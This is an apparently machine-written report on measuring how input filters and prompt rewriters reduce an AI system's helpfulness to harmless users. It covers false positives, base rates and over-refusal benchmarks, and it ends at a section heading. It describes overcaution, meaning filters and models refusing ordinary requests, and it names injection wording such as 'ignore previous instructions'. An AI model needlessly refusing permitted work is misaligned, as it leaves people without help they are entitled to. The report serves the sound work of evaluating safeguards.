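# Measuring the hidden helpfulness cost of input filters and prompt rewriting

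## What input filters and prompt rewriters do to a harmless request

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to a written prompt. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules, so companies that run models often add further safeguards. An input filter is a program, often a small AI model itself, that checks a prompt before the main model answers and can block or divert it. Prompt rewriting is any automatic change made to a prompt for safety, such as paraphrasing it, scrambling or deleting parts of it, or adding instructions.

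Filters and rewriters act on everyone's prompts, and most users mean no harm. This report calls them, and any other safeguard under test, "defenses". If a defense mistakes a harmless prompt for a dangerous one, or makes it worse by changing it, the user gets less help than the main model would have given. Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, found that earlier comparisons of defenses had focused on how well they stop attacks and had largely overlooked how they affect the service legitimate users get.

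### The path of a request

Suppose a nurse pastes a long drug leaflet into a chatbot and asks what amount counts as an overdose and which signs to look for. In a system with every kind of safeguard, the input filter first scores the text and either blocks it or lets it through. A rewriter may then reword the text or wrap it in extra instructions. The main model answers whatever text reaches it, and an output check inspects the answer before the nurse can read it, or while the model is still writing.

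In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the core of a filtered system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt and LLM is the main model. The inner filter returns P unchanged if it finds nothing wrong. Otherwise it returns a stop signal or a canned reply, though some filters return a modified prompt instead and so also act as rewriters. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) divide the process into six stages, from the model's training to a final guard on the output, though few systems use all six.

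The leaflet matters as much as the nurse's question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for Claude users, the automated checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. On Claude Opus 5.5, toxicology requests that could serve good or bad ends may set off the biology check, while everyday health questions, such as those about symptoms, should not. The nurse's question is an everyday one, but several pages on lethal doses and animal toxicity look more like the toxicology requests, and the filter has little besides the text to go on.

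### Families of filters and rewriters

The filters that need the least compute check only the surface of the text. A keyword filter blocks any prompt that contains a listed word, and "overdose" is likely to be on the list. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is according to a language model. It targets attacks that add a string of machine-generated gibberish to a request, so a leaflet in ordinary prose should pass. When Mai and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of seven models, it caused no additional refusals of harmless prompts, but it also stopped no additional attacks, because the newer jailbreaks in their test read like normal writing.

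Trained classifiers learn from labeled examples of harmful and harmless text and return a score. The filter flags any prompt that scores above a threshold, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. A good classifier can in principle distinguish a question about treating an overdose from one about causing it, though alarming words still raise the score. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter built on Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question chosen by the developer. When the question was whether a prompt is harmful, Jev returned 0.59 for "What is suicide?" and 0.88 for a question about choking an opponent in judo. The filter blocked both because its threshold was 0.5.

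A probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful by taking a weighted sum of the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Since the model computes these anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Their system at Anthropic runs a probe on every exchange, including the answer as it is generated, and runs a trained classifier only when the probe's score is high.

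Rewriting is instead based on the idea that many attacks depend on exact wording and ordinary questions mostly do not. A language model paraphrases the prompt, which can remove the disguise from a harmful request. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense that generates answers to several paraphrases and chooses among the answers by majority vote. On one model, the defense cut the success rate of an attack disguised as computer code from 57% to 2%, but it did far less against requests disguised as formal logic. For the nurse, the risk is that a paraphrase drops a qualification, such as "per kilogram of body weight".

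Random perturbation, a cruder defense, makes several copies of the prompt, swaps characters at random in each, collects the model's answers and takes a vote. A sentence is still understandable with a few wrong characters, but a dose may be corrupted, because changing one digit makes it a different dose.

Added safety instructions surround the user's unchanged prompt with reminders to behave responsibly, or with sample refusals for the model to imitate. Mai and colleagues tested one sample-refusal defense on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and it raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless or merely controversial prompts from 46% to 91%. When they read the answers, they found that the model was often refusing the harmful example in the defense and ignoring the user's question.

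Some filters remove suspect text from documents to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack a model that reads it. These filters look for passages that resemble commands and cut them before the model reads the rest. This can remove useful text from a drug leaflet, which consists largely of commands. For example, a filter might cut "Do not exceed the stated dose" when a nurse needs that warning.

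### What the nurse may get back

The most obvious outcome is a refusal, which the nurse can see. A refusal can come even after the main model has written an answer. In the experiment by Cognetti and Krishnamachari, a version with an output check blocked six completed answers to harmless prompts, including an answer about staging a massacre for a television show.

Fallback means that a less capable model answers the flagged request. Whether the user notices depends on the product. Anthropic shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it, but the weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. In September 2025 OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional conversations in ChatGPT to another model, message by message. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison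 (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users received no notice of the switch. A user who does not ask may assume that the usual model gave a poor answer.

An answer to an altered question is even harder to spot, because the model replies fluently to text the nurse did not write and nothing in the reply reveals the difference. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to limit its Claude Fable 5 model on some AI-development requests through methods such as prompt modification, without telling the user, and that it switched to visible fallback after an outcry.

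The model may also hedge, opening with an apology or a warning and then helping in part. The nurse sees the hedging but cannot know whether the model would have hedged without the added safety instruction. Mai and colleagues put such replies in their own category and scored them strictly for both kinds of prompt. They counted a hedged answer to a harmful prompt as compliance, since it may still contain something dangerous, and a hedged answer to a harmless prompt as a refusal, since hedging makes the answer less useful.

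Every request takes longer and uses more computation, even if it passes every check. Mai and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.83 seconds from random perturbation. The most protective combination that Luo and Han recommend added 2.16 seconds on their test hardware. Users sometimes learn the reason for the delay. OpenAI, for example, displays a message that a request needs additional safety checks and offers a faster model that may handle complex requests less well. More often, the delay is unexplained. Developers who build on Claude can also be charged for refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documentation lists categories, including biology, in which the company bills for a refused request even when the model has produced no output.

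An ordinary refusal count sorts replies into "refused" and "answered". Of the replies the nurse might get, only an outright refusal is reliably counted as refused. A weaker model's answer counts as answered, and so does a correct answer to the wrong question. Hedged answers may be counted either way, depending on how the researcher detects refusals. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a common, simple method, searching replies for 14 typical refusal phrases, and found on inspection that it had marked a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. A defense can therefore have a low refusal count because it does little harm to replies, or because the harm takes a form that the count misses.

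### The basic measures, and why the added cost is the one to find

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter flags. Over-refusal is any failure to answer a harmless request, whether a filter or the model itself refused. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Luo and Han, for instance, use "false positive rate" for the share of harmless prompts that the whole system rejects, which is over-refusal.

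The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain forbidden output that succeed. Its value depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose an attacker makes ten independent tries at the same goal, each with a 10% chance of success. The expected rate is 10% if each try counts as an attempt, but about 65% if all ten count as a single attempt that succeeds when any try does. Luo and Han show that published studies use both conventions, so the studies' figures are often not comparable.

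Utility means how well the system does ordinary work. Mai and colleagues measure it as accuracy on 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Luo and Han measure it as how often another model judges the system's answer better than a reference model's. A defense can improve utility and worsen over-refusal at the same time, so either measure alone can mislead. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Luo and Han's most protective combination raised the utility score by 1.4%, but it also raised refusals from zero to 7.6% on 250 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous. Luo and Han suspect that utility rose because the rewriting step refined ordinary questions in a way that drew clearer answers from the model.

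None of these measures yet isolates what the defense did, because the main model also refuses harmless requests through its own training. In the tests by Mai and colleagues, Llama 2 refused 46% of the harmless or controversial prompts with no defense at all, and exactly 46% behind the perplexity filter. Anyone who reported only the second figure would blame the filter for refusals that it had no part in. The quantity to measure is the added cost, the difference in refusals or answer quality between the same model with and without the defense. For refusals it is a subtraction:

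added cost = over-refusal with the defense − over-refusal without it

Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested a small main model on 250 harmless prompts, with and without an input filter. By their automated count, the model alone failed to answer 3. With the filter in front, the system failed to answer 27, of which the filter blocked 24 and the model refused 3. Over-refusal was therefore 10.8%, of which the filter added 9.6 percentage points.

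In that experiment, counting the filter's blocks gives the right answer without a run of the undefended model. When the model would have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway, the count exceeds the number of refusals the filter added. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction for harmful prompts. They can say exactly which refusals came from the filter, but they compare against the undefended model to learn what installing it changed. Even identifying the source of a refusal can be difficult from outside. Claude's API returns the label "refusal" both when a classifier blocks a request and when the model itself refuses, as Anthropic explains in a billing guide, so a developer has to check another field for the category.

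The shortcut errs in the opposite direction for rewriters, because they may block nothing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) ran the same 100 harmless prompts through Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with one defense in place at a time.

| Defense | Harmless prompts refused | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – |
| Filter for improbable text | 8% | 0 points |
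| Random perturbation with a vote | 20% | 12 points |
| Trained classifier | 26% | 18 points |
| Probe on a middle layer of the model | 26% | 18 points |
| Added safety instruction | 39% | 31 points |

The added safety instruction reduced helpfulness more than any of the other defenses, even though it blocked no prompts. The entire loss came from the model refusing questions it would otherwise have answered, so a count of blocked prompts would have missed it. The figures are rough because they come from only 100 prompts (the classifier's 26% has a 95% interval from 18% to 35%), and a newer model might react differently.

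Attack success alone does not measure these effects on harmless requests. The next table uses invented figures for a test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests.

| System | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 | 4 | – |
| Model with a moderate filter | 8 | 7 | 3 points |
| Model with a strict filter | 3 | 30 | 26 points |
| Model with a defense that refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 96 points |

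The system in the bottom row has a perfect score on attack success, as would any system that never answered. Choosing between the moderate and the strict filter requires judging how many nurses' requests it is worth refusing to prevent one attack, a problem that joint scores of safety and usefulness try to handle. The bottom row is less unrealistic than it looks. In one set of tests on Google's Gemini models, Zhang and colleagues found that the configuration with the best safety figure refused between 74% and 100% of the matching harmless requests.

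## What probability theory says about false alarms

The moderate and strict filters in the invented example could be one program with two thresholds. With a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the Jev filter would have let "What is suicide?" through. With a threshold of 0.9, it would also have let through the judo question and every attack that scored below 0.9.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Each threshold gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags (many papers call it recall). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the filter flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A filter that scored prompts at random would trace the diagonal between those corners. Changing the threshold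 only moves the filter along its curve, so catching more attacks with no more false alarms requires a filter with a higher curve.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. Most of that area lies over false positive rates that no service would accept, so a classifier can do well on an overall measure like this and still perform poorly at the low rates that matter. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), classifiers were more accurate overall when they reasoned before judging a text. But at a false positive rate of 1%, one safety classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

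A curve also describes a filter's performance on one particular set of inputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt injection detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. One, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code questions, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools.

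A threshold's value means little outside the filter it belongs to. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. If the filter is a general language model with written instructions, rewording the instructions can have an effect similar to moving a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of such instructions on one model. The most cautious version caught 93% of injections with a false positive rate of 18.9%, and the most lenient caught 11% with a false positive rate of 1.4%.

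### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of those. Any false alarms come from the other 999,900 requests. The table uses two false positive rates similar to those developers have reported from real traffic, which a later section examines.

| | False positive rate 0.38% | False positive rate 0.05% |
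|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 3,800 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.4% | 16% |
| False alarms per attack caught | 40 | about 5 |

The share of flags that are right is the filter's precision. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful, then

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would raise precision at the higher false positive rate only from 2.4% to 2.6%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

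The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for systems that watch agents for rogue behavior, has a base rate of 8.1%. Its best monitor caught 95.4% of rogue runs with a false positive rate of 5.6%. By the same formula, about 60% of its alerts are correct. If the monitor had the same detection and false positive rates on a service where 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, only about 1 alert in 600 would be correct.

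Most flags can be wrong even when the base rate of harmful items is a few percent. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automated grader's 5,000 decisions about model answers with human labels. People had labeled 146 items harmful. The grader flagged 70 of them and wrongly flagged 233 of the other 4,854, a false positive rate of 4.8%. So 77% of its flags were wrong.

The 77% and the 4.8% describe the same grader, and authors sometimes give the two quantities the same name. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from common agent monitors were false, and calls this a high false positive rate. These figures are shares of alarms, and the share of harmless runs that set off an alarm could be far lower.

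For a harmless user, the false positive rate is the number that matters. At 0.38%, the filter flags about 1 harmless request in 260, however many attackers share the service. Precision matters for deciding what to do with a flagged request. In the example, a flag raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 2.4%, so the person is still very probably innocent. That is a reason to try a second check or a fallback answer before refusing.

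### Many checks on one request

Some filters can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long document has to go through in segments. If one flagged segment is enough to flag the whole document, a small error rate grows quickly. A harmless document with n segments passes only if every segment passes. When the filter wrongly flags a share p of segments and its errors are independent, the share of harmless documents it flags is

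1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter flags each harmless segment independently with probability p = 0.5%, the chance that it flags a harmless document of n = 40 segments is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. To keep the rate for whole documents at 0.5%, the filter could flag only about 1 in 8,000 harmless segments.

Errors are rarely independent, because segments of one document resemble each other. However the errors are correlated, the share of flagged documents must lie between 0.5%, if errors always cover whole documents, and 20%, if no document contains more than one error. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range, so correlation usually lowers the total. It also concentrates the errors on certain users. Suppose 5% of documents concern toxicology and the filter wrongly flags 8.1% of their segments, compared with 0.1% of segments elsewhere. The average is still 0.5%, but the filter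 flags about 9% of all 40-segment documents, half the figure under independence, and 97% of those on toxicology. The formula therefore understates the risk for the nurse with the drug leaflet and overstates it for most other people.

The same formula applies to agents, which may read an email, a calendar and a web page during one task. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, which produced 339 outputs, and counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. Some false alarms were on very plain text, such as the message "Password updated.", which PIGuard gave the maximum injection score of 1.00. The table compares Liu's results with what the formula predicts for the average of 3.5 outputs per task.

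| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The formula predicts the observed figures well for three detectors but overestimates them for PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1. Tasks vary in length, which lowers the observed figures a little for every detector. But all five screened the same tasks, so differences in length cannot explain why Prompt Guard 1 flagged more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocked fewer tasks. Prompt Guard 1's errors must occur in the same tasks more often. With only 97 tasks, the observed figures for PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 are also uncertain by about plus or minus nine percentage points.

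The same arithmetic applies to stacked filters. If two filters with false positive rates of 1% and 2% both read every request and either can block it, together they flag about 3% of harmless requests when their errors are independent, but only 2% when the second filter also makes every error the first one makes. Correlation therefore lowers the combined false positive rate in this kind of stack. It raises the rate when the second filter reads only what the first has flagged and both must agree, as in the two-stage design at Anthropic. The combined rate would then be 0.02% with independent errors and 1% with fully overlapping errors. The formula alone cannot show how many harmless requests a real stack blocks, so a later section discusses measurements.

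### What a test of a given size can rule out

If a filter flags none of 100 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be near 3%. A filter with a true false positive rate p flags none of n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, that probability is still 5% when p is 2.95%. The rule of three approximates this limit: after no events in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper limit is 0.57%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

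Many tests of over-refusal are smaller than that. Suppose a developer draws 250 harmless requests at random from ordinary traffic. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.38% would flag none of them 39% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would flag none 88% of the time. A test with no flagged requests would therefore hardly distinguish the two filters, although the first produces more than seven times as many false alarms.

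When there are some flags, the result needs an interval around it. The usual textbook interval estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate alone, so it shrinks to nothing as that rate approaches zero, a failure that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) demonstrates for small tests of language models. The Wilson interval avoids this by finding which true rates are compatible with the observed count. For an observed rate r in n trials, its limits are

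(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 19 flags in 5,000 harmless requests, r is 0.38% and the interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.59%. In the example with one million requests, that means somewhere between 2,400 and 5,900 false alarms, and between 1.6% and 3.8% of flags being right. The exact figures are uncertain, but the conclusion that nearly all flags are false alarms holds across the whole interval.

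Small tests can detect large effects. The filter that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested added 24 refusals on 250 prompts, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 6.5% to 13.9%, well above zero. Comparing two systems is harder. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examined a published over-refusal test in which OpenAI's o1 handled about 232 of 250 prompts correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled about 222. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the gap is 4 percentage points with a margin of about 5 either way, so the test does not establish which model is better.

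All these limits assume independent trials. If 5,000 segments come from 125 long documents, a few documents on one subject that tends to trigger the filter can account for most of the flags, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Youden's J

A developer comparing several filters may want one number that covers both kinds of error. Youden's J, which dates from 1950, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. On the ROC graph, it is the height of the filter's point above the diagonal. A perfect filter scores 1, while random guessing, flagging everything and flagging nothing all score 0, so refusing more does not by itself raise J. *RefusalBench* (2026) used J to study how models themselves refuse biology questions. J fell from 0.667 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Claude Opus 4.7, entirely because the newer model refused more harmless questions, a change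 that a count of refused dangerous requests would not have shown.

J doesn't depend on base rates because each of its two parts is a share within one group. Doubling the number of harmless requests in a test doesn't change the expected false positive rate, so J should stay the same too. This makes J suitable for some purposes, such as comparing how often different models misbehave. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) considers an automated judge that estimates these rates, and shows that the difference it is expected to measure between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J. If J is 0.5, a true gap of 10 percentage points shows up as 5, however common the misbehavior is.

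For a filter on ordinary traffic, the same property is a weakness. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of attacks caught and a percentage point of false alarms, even though in the example with one million requests these amount to 1 harmful request and 9,999 harmless ones. The filter that catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.38% has a J of 0.946. One that catches 99% with a false positive rate of 3% has a higher J, 0.96, but would stop 4 more attacks while raising about 26,000 more false alarms.

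Real moderation models show the same reversal. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested ten of them on the same items, about half of them harmful. Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones (J = 0.65), while OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1% (J = 0.36). But if only 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful, Gemma would make about 270 errors, nearly all false alarms, and OLMo about 102. Hu found OLMo the better choice when harmful content is rare and both kinds of error count equally. The later section on comparing defenses discusses how to weigh the errors when they don't count equally.

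J can also hide how false positives compound across rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) used J to judge how well models apply 23 separate safety rules, and also reported the share of harmless actions on which at least one rule fired. If each rule had a false positive rate of 0.5% and the errors were independent, about 11% of harmless actions would set off at least one rule.

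### Detectors as hypothesis tests

The calculations so far start from a filter with a fixed threshold and give the resulting number of false alarms. Statisticians designing a hypothesis test instead first choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, then set the test to stay within it. Punjabi argues in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026) that developers use jailbreak detectors as hypothesis tests without guaranteeing such a limit. The hypothesis being tested is that a prompt is harmless, so a false alarm is a Type I error.

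Punjabi's remedy is a permutation test on paraphrases. Suppose a language model writes 19 harmless rewordings of a harmless prompt, and the detector scores all 20 texts. If the original is no more likely than any rewording to score high, it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming top. A rule that flags the original only when it alone comes top will then raise false alarms at most 5% of the time. In general, with m rewordings, the test computes

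p-value = (1 + number of rewordings that score at least as high as the original) / (m + 1)

and flags the prompt if the p-value is no greater than the chosen rate.

This assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the original and its rewordings would leave the joint probability distribution of their scores unchanged. The scores need not be equal or independent. The limit on false alarms then holds for any number of rewordings and any classifier, even an inaccurate one or one whose workings are secret. But the smallest p-value the test can produce with m rewordings is 1/(m + 1). Guaranteeing a false positive rate of 0.38% would therefore take at least 263 rewordings of every prompt, and 0.05% would take at least 1,999, each of which the detector has to score.

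Punjabi audited five production classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The audit started from 150 prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but the spread shows that default thresholds are not comparable across products.

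Punjabi then used the paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. False positive rates fell to between 11% and 23%. Detection of harmful prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, also fell, from between 36% and 100% to 42% for Llama Guard 4 and between 10% and 14% for the other four. The J of those four was therefore at most 0.03 and may have been negative, which means they flagged harmful prompts about as often as harmless ones. The method itself probably explains much of this, because rewordings of a harmful request are usually harmful too, so there is no reason to expect the original to stand out among them.

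Exchangeability is partly testable, because if it holds, every rank is equally likely and the p-values are spread evenly. Punjabi's p-values were clearly uneven. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the uniform one, was between 0.13 and 0.28, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Tied scores can cause some unevenness, but a gap that large for all five classifiers counts against exchangeability, at least for these prompts and this way of paraphrasing.

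There is also reason to expect it to fail, because a person wrote the original and a language model wrote the rewordings. If the original asks how to "kill" a frozen program and most rewordings say "close" or "stop", the original will tend to score higher than the rewordings, and the test will flag it too often. This is especially likely for prompts chosen for their alarming words.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how strongly wording affects such classifiers, using model answers instead of prompts. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41. Exchangeability allows scores to vary as long as the original has no special place among them, so this gap alone does not refute it. A second result is more directly relevant. Among answers that Granite Guardian confidently rated safe, fewer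 than 1% had an ordinary paraphrase that it rated unsafe, but the share rose to 18.9% when the researchers rewrote the answers in styles such as legalese and pirate talk. A guarantee based on one style of paraphrase may therefore fail for people who write in another.

Punjabi also proposes a version that needs less computation because it learns its threshold from a separate set of calibration prompts instead of rewording each new request. New prompts must resemble the calibration set. Random draws from the same traffic would meet this requirement, but traffic changes, and *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that the assumption fails by design when someone picks the new inputs adversarially after seeing the calibration set. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over both the calibration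 set and the new prompts, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains for a similar method in robotics. A filter could keep to its guaranteed rate of 1% across all harmless requests while flagging half of those about toxicology, if toxicology made up less than 2% of the total.

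## Tests with harmless prompts that look dangerous

Researchers collect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and count how many a filter flags or a model refuses. This can expose weak spots that a low average false alarm rate can hide. A few hundred of these prompts can reveal an error that would rarely appear in a random sample of ordinary requests.

### How researchers build the test sets

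Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, the oldest widely used set, in 2023. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, in ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, which keep the alarming wording but change the meaning, for instance by replacing the process with a person. Without the contrasts, a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. When XSTest is used on a chatbot, a judge classifies each answer as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A filter is scored only on whether it flags each prompt.

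Justin Cui and colleagues automated the process for OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories. A language model rewrites harmful requests into harmless ones on similar subjects, and other models discard any they still classify as harmful. In an invented example, a request for help forging a signature might become a question about how banks detect forged signatures. A hard subset contains roughly 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, and 600 harmful prompts serve as a control. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, and those that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too.

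Bang An and colleagues published PHTest in 2024. Its prompts are also generated, but the generator searches for harmless wording that a particular model will refuse. One prompt is a question about how to kill a mosquito. Each prompt has the label "harmless" or, if its harmlessness is debatable, "controversial".

NotInject tests prompt injection detectors in the same way. Hao Li and colleagues collected 339 harmless prompts containing words common in injected instructions. A third of the prompts (113) contain one such word, a third contain two and a third contain three. For example, many attacks tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, but a programmer may use the same word to ask whether to ignore a warning.

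How researchers choose the prompts affects what the refusal rates mean. XSTest contains prompts that researchers expected to confuse a model. The hard subset of OR-Bench and much of PHTest consist of prompts that particular models have already refused, so those models score badly on them by construction. A newer model may do better only because it wrongly refuses different prompts.

### What filters score

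The most detailed recent comparison is *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba. It tests the team's own filter, a probe that reads the main model's activations, against eight others. For six of the nine filters, the table gives the percentage of prompts each one flagged. Alpaca is a set of plain instructions for training assistants, and WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

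| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| PGuard (one of six versions) | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| GradSafe | 14.89 | 5.93 | 0.14 | 1.45 |
| SIREN | 25.75 | 19.07 | 3.59 | 6.26 |

WildGuard had the lowest rate of any filter on XSTest and YuFeng-XGuard the lowest on OR-Bench, so developers who looked at only one of these sets would pick different filters depending on which one they used. Small design changes also matter. When the team built the same version of PGuard on a different main model, its rate on OR-Bench rose from 2.18% to 12.77%.

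The Alibaba team's XSTest figures may not be comparable with other people's. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.4%, but none of the rates in the table is. The team must have used a different selection of prompts or averaged its results in some way.

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three filters on encrypted prompts, which the company running the model can't read. The encrypted filters made the same decisions as ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases, so the results should hold without encryption. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%). GradSafe flagged 2 (0.2%), about a thirtieth of the rate the Alibaba team reported for it. The two groups ran GradSafe on different versions of Llama. GradSafe examines the main model's internal calculations, so changing the model in effect changes the filter.

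A third filter, JBShield, flagged none of the 1,000 prompts. It also did not lower the average attack success rate, which was 11.0% with or without it, compared with 7.1% with Llama Guard. A low flag rate on these prompt sets is therefore weak evidence that a filter works well unless it also blocks attacks.

XSTest's unsafe contrasts let researchers measure how often a filter misses unsafe prompts as well as how often it flags safe ones. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, used XSTest to test Arbiter, a filter that writes one argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, then decides between them. Arbiter flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.8%) and missed 6 of the 200 unsafe ones. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the rate of flagged safe prompts is 2.8% to 8.2%. The extra reasoning also makes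 Arbiter slower, at 0.66 seconds per prompt compared with 0.07 for a comparable filter without reasoning.

### Why the rates do not carry over to ordinary use

The most obvious reason is that ordinary users rarely write such prompts. If 1 in 200 requests resembled those in XSTest and a filter wrongly flagged 10% of them, they would add 0.05 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. Five of the six filters in the table flagged less than 1% of Alpaca's plain instructions.

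A filter can still wrongly flag a larger share of real conversations than of a tricky set, so its rate on the tricky set is not an upper limit. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.3% of OR-Bench but 10.3% of WildChat. Some of those WildChat flags may be correct, because people send abusive and sexual requests to chatbots, and the result depends on how well the team removed them. But real conversations also contain long pasted texts, role-play and half-finished sentences, which a set of short, tidy questions doesn't test.

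The tricky sets also don't reliably show which filter will cause less trouble in practice. Among the eight rival filters in the Alibaba comparison, those with lower rates on XSTest tended, if anything, to have higher rates on WildChat (rank correlation about −0.4). Eight filters are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show no sign of the positive one that a developer would need. For example, GradSafe was among the worst three on XSTest but flagged the least of WildChat.

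Some filters may flag harmless prompts that look dangerous only slightly more often than ordinary ones. Min and colleagues also ran Llama Guard on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions, and it flagged 11 (1.4%). The difference between this rate and its 2.2% on OR-Bench could be due to chance.

A high rate on a tricky set is still useful because it shows that the filter handles a certain kind of request badly. For people who often make such requests, that rate may be closer to their experience than the average over all traffic. To estimate the total loss of helpfulness, a developer also needs to know how common those requests are.

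### Keyword shortcuts and training for the test

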